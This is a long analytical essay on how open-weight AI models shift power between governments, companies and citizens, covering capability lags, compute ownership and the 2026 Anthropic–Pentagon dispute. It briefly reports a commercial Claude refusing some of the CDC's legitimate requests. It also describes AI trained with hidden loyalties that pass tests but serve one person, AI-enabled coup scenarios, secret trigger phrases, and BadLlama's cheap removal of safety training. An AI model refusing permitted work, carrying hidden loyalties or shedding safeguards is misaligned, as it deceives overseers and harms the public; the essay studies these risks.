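Suppose a tax office wants an open model to help its inspectors. Staff first download the model's weight files and compute a short fingerprint of each one. If the fingerprints match those the developer published, nobody has altered the files in transit. Staff should also choose a file format that can hold only numbers, because files in some older formats can run hidden commands when opened. They then carry the files to the office's isolated network on a disk.

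None of these checks shows whether the developer trained something harmful into the model. The office has to test for that by examining how the model behaves, for example by asking it thousands of questions about tax law and having security staff inspect code it writes. Such tests catch common faults more reliably than they catch behaviour that only a secret phrase triggers. War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) warns that the whole supply chain for AI software is very hard to audit.

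The office can then fine-tune the model on its own case files. Cheung found that Chinese military researchers often use a cheap method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds a correction made by multiplying two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

In a 13-billion-parameter Llama, a typical W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 81,920 numbers. The office trains only those, about 0.3% of the original, so it needs far less memory and computing time. Its inspectors might then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one in each, so that the office can train the model to produce answers more like those.

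Fine-tuning a model on secrets creates a new way to leak them, because the model may repeat what it learned to anyone who can question it. The model also learns the flaws in the files. Zoe Haver, who wrote Recorded Future's study, told the NZ Herald that a model trained on Chinese intelligence reports would pick up the ruling party's ideology, which fills them. The agency would then produce reports that match what its leaders already believe, only faster.

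Most of the practical value probably comes from the last step, connecting the model to the office's internal systems. When an inspector asks about a company, a search program finds the relevant tax returns and adds them to the question before the model answers. The returns stay in the database, where the office can update them and restrict who sees them. An office can also let the model take actions, such as opening an audit or sending a letter, but the state is then responsible for the model's mistakes.

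### What the maker still controls

Fine-tuning changes only some of a model's behavior. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws about 19% of the time when given an ordinary request for a program, and about 27% of the time when the request mentioned that the program was for Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have caused the difference. It thought that DeepSeek had probably not intended this, and that the model's political training had also affected the code it wrote.

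Other biases are closer to what the developer wanted. In *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, Colville describes evidence that Alibaba's models lean towards "positive messaging" about China when they answer foreigners. This may not matter to a ministry that uses Alibaba's Qwen to sort tax forms, but it should concern one that uses the model to brief diplomats. That ministry would have to find the bias before it could remove it through training.

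Dependence on future releases is harder to fix. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) says developers around the world have made more than 100,000 models from Qwen. In November 2026 Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and perhaps restricting "world-leading" language models. Tencent and Moonshot had meanwhile reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models.

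Singapore keeps every Qwen model it has downloaded, and an old one may work well enough for translation for years. An agency that defends computer networks will fall behind sooner with an old model, because attackers get better tools. It can switch to another developer's model, but its LoRA adapters work only with the model they were trained on, so it must repeat the fine-tuning. It can reuse its case files, test questions and database connections, which makes them a better investment than the tuned model.

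The draft Chinese rules would restrict exports but not domestic use, so the PLA might keep getting models that ministries in other countries could no longer download. Switzerland depends less on such decisions because its universities can train a successor to Apertus with their own code and data, as long as the government keeps funding it.

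## How much power a downloaded model gives without a data centre

Switzerland can train a successor to its Apertus model, but few others who download a model could do the same. Most have only the weights and whatever hardware they can afford. People who expect open AI to weaken governments tend to assume that this is enough, because the free models are nearly as good as the best ones. Those who think governments will benefit more reply that a model does little without chips to run it on.

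### How far open models trail closed ones

The open-weight lag is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on a given measure. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reported that the lag had averaged four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. A four-month lag can therefore correspond to a larger difference in ability than it suggests, for example when closed models have just made a big jump.

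The scores are also uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, one of the best open models that spring, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty interval from 148.4 to 159.3 that includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2. The gap between the two models is probably more certain than this suggests, because a fault in the tests would tend to shift both scores in the same direction.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured only hacking ability and found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

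The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole break-in by itself. One network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and none has defenders trying to remove the intruder. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so open models had been catching up.

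More recent estimates of the lag differ. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported a lag of six to seven months in October for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The tests differ from AISI's, so this doesn't show that the lag had grown again. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found a shorter lag in general ability. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

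The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared, so any figure depends partly on when it is measured. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a government that refuses to use Chinese models adds about three months to its lag.

The measured gap between open models and the frontier depends on the choice of test at least as much as on the date. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its combined measure put DeepSeek's model eight months behind, twice Epoch AI's average. Developers can train their models on questions like those in public tests, and comparisons on private tests have tended to show a wider gap.

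Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that using one set of tests for every year is a mistake, because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". Once a test has become easy, an open model that passes it looks equal to a much better closed one.

Evidence from actual use suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro is good but not quite among the leading models. Agent Arena ranks models by how they perform on long tasks set by real users, using measures such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. In Moonshot's own tests, it almost equalled Claude Opus 5.5 on one set of programming tasks but scored less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra on one of the hacking tests, partly because Moonshot had deliberately left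 hacking material out of the training data.

All these figures compare open models with publicly available closed ones. A company may have a better unreleased model, and a government with early access to it would be ahead of users of open models by more than the measured lag.

### What a lag of a few months means

A lag in months says little until one knows how fast AI is improving. A common way to measure that is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every T months for the best closed models. If they can now do tasks of length h, then L months ago they could do tasks of length h ÷ 2^(L/T). Open models that trail by L months are at that earlier level, so closed models can do tasks that are longer by a factor of

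2^(L/T).

Several estimates made in 2026 put T, the time in which the length of job a model can do doubles, at about four months. If open models lag closed ones by four months, as Epoch AI estimates, the best closed model can do jobs twice as long as the best open one can, such as eight hours against four. For hacking, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length was doubling every 4.7 months. With AISI's figure of four to seven months for the lag, the factor is about 1.8 to 2.8.

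Taking both numbers from the same tests is better, and *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* does this for hacking. It gives a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024 and, by coincidence, also puts GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, 5.7 months behind. The lag equals one doubling time, so the factor is again 2.

People who want to run AI at home are further behind, because the leading open models are far too big for a home computer. An August 2025 study in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year. A full year's lag would give a factor of 8.

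| Comparison | Lag (months) | Doubling time (months) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI's average lag | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Hacking, AISI's short tasks | 4 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Hacking, AISI's simulated networks | 7 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Hacking, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2 |
| General ability, a model on a home computer | up to 12 | 4 | up to 8 |

These factors are only a rough guide, because in the first and last rows the lag and the doubling time come from different kinds of test. Progress is also uneven. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its results don't predict whether open models will make the same jumps.

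A model that can only do tasks half as long as another model can may be far less useful for some work and just as useful for other work. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the 32-step break-in and then stalled, and an attacker who completes only a third of the steps may gain nothing. A translator who never gives a model more than ten minutes' work would not notice the difference.

The amount of computing used for each attempt can matter more than the lag. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when GPT-5.3 Codex retried the tasks it had failed, this time with a budget of 10 million tokens, the length of task it could do half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Some of that gain may come from having a second try, but it is larger than the factor of 2 from the lag. Someone who can afford to run an older model for longer may therefore do better than someone with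 a newer model and little money.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the Qwen model that Willison ran on his laptop, but it uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the model may use any of the others for the next token.

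The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes in their usual form, which uses 16 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 4 bits cuts this to about 1.4 terabytes but reduces quality somewhat. Even the compressed model is far too large for a single consumer graphics card, according to IT之家. A standard server with eight Nvidia B300 data-centre chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, can hold it with room left for its working memory, and costs roughly half a million dollars. The uncompressed model needs three such servers.

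Running a single copy of the model costs too much for almost any private person, but a newspaper, a criminal gang or a poor country's tax office could afford it, and none of them would need a data centre.

They could also rent access to the model. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At that price, the model could read a 300-page contract of about 200,000 tokens and write a short summary for 42 cents. Other companies can also host the model, though large companies need an agreement with Moonshot. But renting puts a company between the user and the model again, and the authorities can give that company orders.

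Other open models cost less. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens on an attempt at its simulated networks. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the others, but about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with Claude.

### The same model with 8 chips and with 80,000

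Suppose a group of activists owns one server with 8 chips, and an intelligence agency has 80,000 of the same chips. Both have downloaded the same open model. If the server can run 20 copies at once, the agency can run 200,000. The agency has 10,000 times as much AI labour, although its model is no cleverer.

This matters most for jobs that divide into many separate pieces, such as reading the messages of everyone in the country to list the people who criticise the government. If the agency can finish that in an hour, the activists would need 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. But an activist who wants to know how to hide a source's name in a document needs only one copy of the model, and the agency wouldn't get the same answer any sooner.

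Many jobs lie somewhere in between because they involve trying repeatedly. If a model succeeds at something in a fraction p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose each attempt at a task has a 1% chance of success. If activists run 20 copies of a model at once, there is an 18% chance that at least one succeeds, while an agency running 200,000 copies is practically certain to succeed. But the activists can try again, and after 25 rounds, or 500 attempts, their chance is over 99%. If each round takes a day, the agency's advantage is a few weeks. If the chance per attempt were zero, more chips would help neither of them, which is why a better model can still beat a larger number of worse ones. Repeated attempts also help only when someone can tell which ones worked, which is much easier for a break-in than for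 an intelligence report.

The agency's advantage is smaller than it looks for two other reasons. First, it has to watch the whole country, while the activists can use all 8 of their chips for one goal, and ten thousand such groups would together own as many chips as the agency. Second, the agency still needs people to act on what its copies find. Hammond's tax department was slow to act even when it knew which firms were fake, and 200,000 assistants could have found more fake firms without making it act any faster.

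### Who owns the chips

Few governments own anything close to 80,000 advanced AI chips. Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI computer, has 5,448. The Swiss supercomputer used to train Apertus has a little over 10,000.

Companies own most of the world's AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) catalogued about 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the dataset in 2025, up from about 40% in 2019. Governments and universities owned most of the rest. The most powerful public machine in the catalogue, the American government's El Capitan, had less than a quarter of the computing power of Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. These figures are rough, because the catalogue covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total and militaries hide some of what they have.

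Even rich governments own less compute than the largest companies, but they can narrow the gap by renting chips, as the Pentagon does, and in a war they could take over data centres on their territory. A small country whose companies rent all their compute from abroad has few data centres to take over. It still gains from open models, because one server can give a few hundred officials something close to the best AI, but it doesn't get the labour of 200,000 copies of the model.

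### Whether the owner of a model can improve it

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in August 2026 that people with open weights can use a model "but not improve upon it". He gave this as a reason why openness worries him less than it did when OpenAI was new. He and others then expected advanced AI to consist of clever algorithms, and anyone who obtained them through a leak could have competed with the leading laboratory. Progress has instead depended heavily on compute, which cannot leak.

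Fine-tuning can improve a model for a particular job, so Alexander presumably means that owners can't push a model's general ability past the frontier. But Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, whose weights it had published in the summer. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks, here from hundreds of fields, and the training strengthens whatever worked. It also changed part of the model's design so that long documents need less computing. Another organisation with comparable chips, data and staff could have started from the same weights. The claim is therefore true of hobbyists but not of a large company, and it may or may not be true of a rich state.

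Switzerland's experience suggests that a state needs more than chips. Developers estimate that training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so the Swiss model Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 6.3 × 10^24. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took slightly fewer, 5.8 × 10^24, yet it is a much stronger model. It came out several months later, and its mixture-of-experts design gets more out of each calculation. Moonshot also had a large staff dedicated to building models.

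Small owners might instead pool their chips over the internet. Ordinary training makes this impractical because the chips must exchange corrections after every step, and internet connections are too slow for that. Newer methods let each participant train a separate copy of the model for a while and then send the others a compressed summary of what changed. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. About 30 contributors on three continents supplied the chips.

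Covenant-72B, which the Templar project finished training in early 2026, was the largest distributed training run up to that time. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 calculations. That is about a twelfth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5 and a thousandth of Epoch AI's admittedly speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Distributed training runs had grown eightfold in a little over a year, but the leading companies' runs were growing at a similar pace.

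Participants typically supplied servers with eight data-centre chips, because each of them had to hold a full copy of the model. Training a model takes more memory than running it, commonly about 16 bytes per parameter. For a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, each participant would need about 45 terabytes, or roughly 20 servers with eight B300 chips each. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because the model can practise on many separate machines that rarely communicate. If small groups ever prove Alexander wrong, they will probably do it this way. In 2025 Prime Intellect used distributed reinforcement learning to improve a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, mostly in mathematics and programming.

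For now, people without large amounts of compute have to wait for the next free model, whose developer may also run short of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases after the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. American companies have also made it harder to train a model on a better model's answers. Many people credit this practice, called distillation, for much of China's progress. The article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, which would raise the factor from 2 to nearly 5 if the doubling time is four months. The nine-month lag is a forecast by journalists, and the most recent measurement, Raschka's, doesn't yet show such an increase.

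### Who controls the open models and the programs that run them

If many organisations made good open models, it would matter less that any one of them might stop. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied this by counting downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. It covered 851,000 models, leaving out those that hardly anyone used, and counted at most one download of each model per user per day.

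Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60% of model downloads before late 2022, but their share then fell sharply. For models less than a year old in August 2025, individuals and online communities accounted for more than half of downloads, Chinese developers for 17% and American developers for 16%.

Power is less widely spread than this suggests, because many of the individuals and communities were repackaging somebody else's model, and few can supply one worth adapting. The most popular single source, with 16% of downloads, was a community known for compressing models so that they run on home computers. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together had 14%, which was most of China's share, and Longpre and colleagues think they may be the start of a new concentration. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data also fell, from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

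Download counts are a poor guide to what governments do. A student who tries ten models in an evening adds more downloads than a ministry that downloads one model and copies it to a thousand computers.

Development of the programs that run the models has become more concentrated too. llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023, lets people run models on ordinary computers by storing the parameters in a compressed form, and many other programs depend on it. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examined 7,681 changes that the project had accepted by March 2026. Individuals wrote about 65% of the changes in the early months but only about 30% by 2026, when companies and the project's core team wrote most of the rest. About 800 changes concerned Nvidia's chips, nearly twice as many as concerned Apple's. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging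 Face, which runs the main website for open models.

Lee and colleagues conclude that running models at home spreads their use more widely, while control passes to chipmakers, distributors and the core maintainers. This extends the argument Widder made earlier with Whittaker and West that openness leaves most of the large companies' power intact. The evidence on who does the work is good, but the evidence on who has control is weaker. Individuals' share of the work may have fallen only because companies added so much, and anyone can still copy the code and continue without Hugging Face, as the developers of LibreOffice did without Oracle. Judging by Astra Linux and Red Star OS, a government with a few good engineers could realistically maintain its own version, but a hobbyist depends on the maintainers to keep the program working with new models.

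### Which threats need much compute

Evasion needs the least compute of the three kinds of threat to a government. Someone who wants banned information or help disguising a payment only needs to ask a few questions, and a year-old model can often answer them. The agency's 80,000 chips don't make the model on the activist's laptop less useful, but they may help the agency catch her in other ways, such as comparing her spending with her declared income. A rich state can therefore recover some of what it loses to evasion.

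Replacing government services needs the most computing power. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a private service gives legal and tax advice to a million people, and each of them receives 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words, a day. At Moonshot's price for output, this would cost $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year. That is only $73 per customer a year, which a company could easily recover in fees. But the service would need a company that owns a data centre or pays a great deal to use someone else's, and a government can find, tax and regulate such a company.

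The power a downloaded model gives without a data centre varies most for attacks. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published in the browser's code but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to produce, which any criminal gang could afford. Firefox's developers could protect users by shipping fixes sooner, which depends more on better organisation than on chips.

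Whoever has the best models and the most compute still has an advantage against harder targets. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reached a similar verdict on Kimi K3 in a joint test. A government with access to those closed models has perhaps half a year to find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers can download an equally good model, a head start that governments without access don't get.

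## Whether a developer's refusal restrains a government

A government can use the strongest closed models only if a company supplies them, and the company can refuse or set conditions. Open weights take that power away from the company. How much the public loses as a result depends on how far a developer's refusal can restrain a government. A long dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 gives some evidence on this.

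### Why rulers have needed cooperation

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers granted rights largely because they needed soldiers and money for their wars. Subjects could hide their grain, dodge recruiters or revolt, so rulers often found it easier to bargain. Many eventually accepted parliaments with a say over taxes.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this argument to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). A government that relies on taxes from AI companies and uses AI for administration and some of its fighting has less reason to care whether its citizens cooperate. This can happen without anyone planning it, and elections and courts may continue for years while rulers gradually lose their practical reasons for respecting them.

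Oil states offer a rough comparison. Saudi Arabia's government long relied on oil money, collected almost no tax from its citizens and never gave them an elected national parliament. Norway also became rich from oil but stayed democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. If AI has a similar effect, established democracies have less to fear than other countries. But the comparison may understate the risk, because a government with oil money still needs people to work as police and clerks, and AI might replace them.

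Those people can refuse orders, which sometimes matters more than any bargain over taxes. In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power, but the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even routine repression takes many willing people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 inhabitants, as well as many informants.

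A ruler who gives such work to AI no longer needs all those employees, but he still needs somebody to supply the AI. A handful of developers could then refuse, as the employees once could. They understand the technology better than a clerk does and can afford lawyers. But a ruler can threaten five companies more easily than 91,000 people, and he needs only one of the five to agree.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

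Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), of the research group Forethought, describe a more deliberate danger in *AI-enabled coups*, which is that someone could use AI to seize power. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that established democracies are also at risk. Like Tilly, they start from rulers' dependence on other people, since even dictators now need others to fight and govern for them. The report describes three ways AI could end this dependence.

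A leader could build an AI workforce loyal only to him. Suppose a president replaces officials and officers with AI systems, one department at a time. A human officer ordered to arrest the opposition leader may ask whether the order is legal, or warn her, but a system trained to obey the president would do neither. He wouldn't have to hide the replacement, because each step could pass as a way to save money.

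AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. An executive at an AI company, or an intruder, might train a model to behave normally in every test but serve that person at a critical moment. Developers increasingly use their models to help build the next ones, so the loyalty could pass from one generation to another. An army could then buy a system with this loyalty without its commanders knowing whom the system served.

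A few people could have AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. This could happen if a company used its AI to speed up its research and kept the results to itself. Senior staff or officials could then increase their power until nobody could stop them.

Davidson and colleagues describe AI that outperforms the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Their account is mostly a forecast, and nobody has staged such a coup. But an obedient workforce for surveillance requires far less capable AI, because current models can already read messages and match records. Such surveillance was one of the two uses that Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

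### Anthropic's two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they used special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for the public and allowed uses such as offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision.

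In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on its new GenAI.mil portal and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was never written to address.

The second argument is that an agency could use AI to learn things about millions of people that legislators never expected it to learn, without breaking any law. This is why a promise to obey the law did not satisfy Anthropic. Agencies may lawfully hold a great deal of information about Americans, some of it from data brokers, and until recently nobody had time to read most of it. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) warned that applying AI to these collections could invade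 privacy and discourage people from speaking freely.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said he had many other suppliers, none of which would ever have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

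The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the other that they can't do without it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade anyone who did business with the military to do any business with Anthropic.

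Agencies obeyed quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury removed it within a week. On 2 March, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, described Anthropic in a memo as an unacceptable threat to national security, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. But on the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here".

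OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the agreement's safety measures as "safety theater", though he ran a competing company that had just lost the customer and so wasn't an impartial judge. The agreement let Hegseth punish one leading developer without losing access to leading models.

### Two courts and two laws

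Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures later that month. On 27 August she made her order permanent, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misused a law about sabotage. Her ruling doesn't oblige the government to buy Claude, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* points out.

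But the government won the case in Washington. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there, refused to suspend the designation under the second law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI while the United States was at war with Iran. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

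Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to block work the department considered necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

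Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the full court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

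For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use Claude.

### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. Claude Gov gave requests a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores either. If an officer had used Claude to monitor Americans, the company would have learned of it only from a leak or an admission.

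Katsas was concerned with a different kind of limit, which a developer trains into the model. It can work without anyone watching. In 2025 the CDC, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Anthropic could in principle train a future Claude Gov to refuse surveillance work. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, so it might notice and reject such a version, but it would then have to find another model.

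Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the armed forces of AI. *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that they used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. By then the Pentagon also had OpenAI as a supplier, and it later signed agreements with several other companies. These facts do not show whether any agency has used AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous killing.

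The refusal was more useful for making the dispute public. Officials had to ask for "all lawful uses" in writing, and their emails later became evidence in court. Staff at OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Anthropic could also afford the fight. On 19 November it sold shares to the public for the first time, at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A start-up with one big government customer would probably have agreed to those terms.

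Some people think a company should not have this power at all. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces rely on. As an example of the problem, Michael said that Anthropic had offered in a December 2025 meeting to grant exceptions to its limits, and that the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to get them.

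A supplier that announces its limits in advance and lets the customer leave has much less power over a war than one that can stop a weapon from working. No commander would want to call a supplier during an attack, and voters cannot remove Amodei, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in military decisions beyond the two limits, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

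### The access orders of June 2026

In June 2026 the government used its power over closed models in the opposite direction, putting export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two new Anthropic models. Anthropic withdrew them. Officials said the models might bypass their security restrictions, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. A few weeks later the company and the government agreed on safeguards, and the government lifted the controls. The government also approved customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

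There may have been good reasons for both measures. If a model can help people break into computers and its safeguards don't work, someone should be able to stop its release. But the same powers would let a government remove a model because it was useful to the opposition, or leave a hostile newspaper off a list of approved customers. Customers would have little say because the government would be dealing with the developer.

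The developer of a closed model can refuse to serve the government, but the government can also order the developer to stop serving everyone else. In February, Anthropic refused the Pentagon in the hope of protecting the public from surveillance. In June, its customers lost access to two models because of a government order.

### What changes when the weights are open

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer stop a government from using them. An agency can download a model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, run it on an isolated network, and retrain it without asking anyone. Licences that forbid certain uses do little to prevent them. Meta's terms banned military use of Llama, but Chinese army researchers still built ChatBIT from it.

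Refusals trained into a model are only slightly harder to get around. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues used fine-tuning to undo most of the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200, without losing its general abilities. A developer can make this harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with hacking. That works poorly for surveillance, because summarising a dissident's letters takes the same ability as summarising a customer's complaint.

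Claude Gov differs less from an open model than it seems, since Anthropic could neither monitor nor switch off the copies it had delivered. But an agency still has to negotiate with the developer for its first copy of a closed model and for every new version. It can use an open model without telling any outsider what it wants, so no company can object and there are no emails with a developer for a court to find.

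Open weights also keep a government from cutting off every user through a single company. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, Anthropic could have stopped offering it in June, but people who had already downloaded it would have kept their copies. A newspaper running the model on its own server could have kept using it, and the order would have affected the newspaper only when it wanted the next version.

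### A surveillance workforce, with and without open models

Suppose the president of a country of 50 million people wants AI to read everyone's messages, tax returns and travel records each day and list those who are organising against him. At the Stasi's ratio of officers to citizens, he would need about 280,000 officers. If the AI reads 10,000 tokens a day about each person, it reads 500 billion tokens a day in total. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens for its best open model, so at that price the reading would cost $1 million a day. The president can pay that, although he would also need many chips or a host willing to run the model for him.

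First suppose that all capable models are closed. The president asks a developer, which refuses. He then asks the next one. If there are five suitable developers and each would refuse with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, the chance that all five refuse is

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33.

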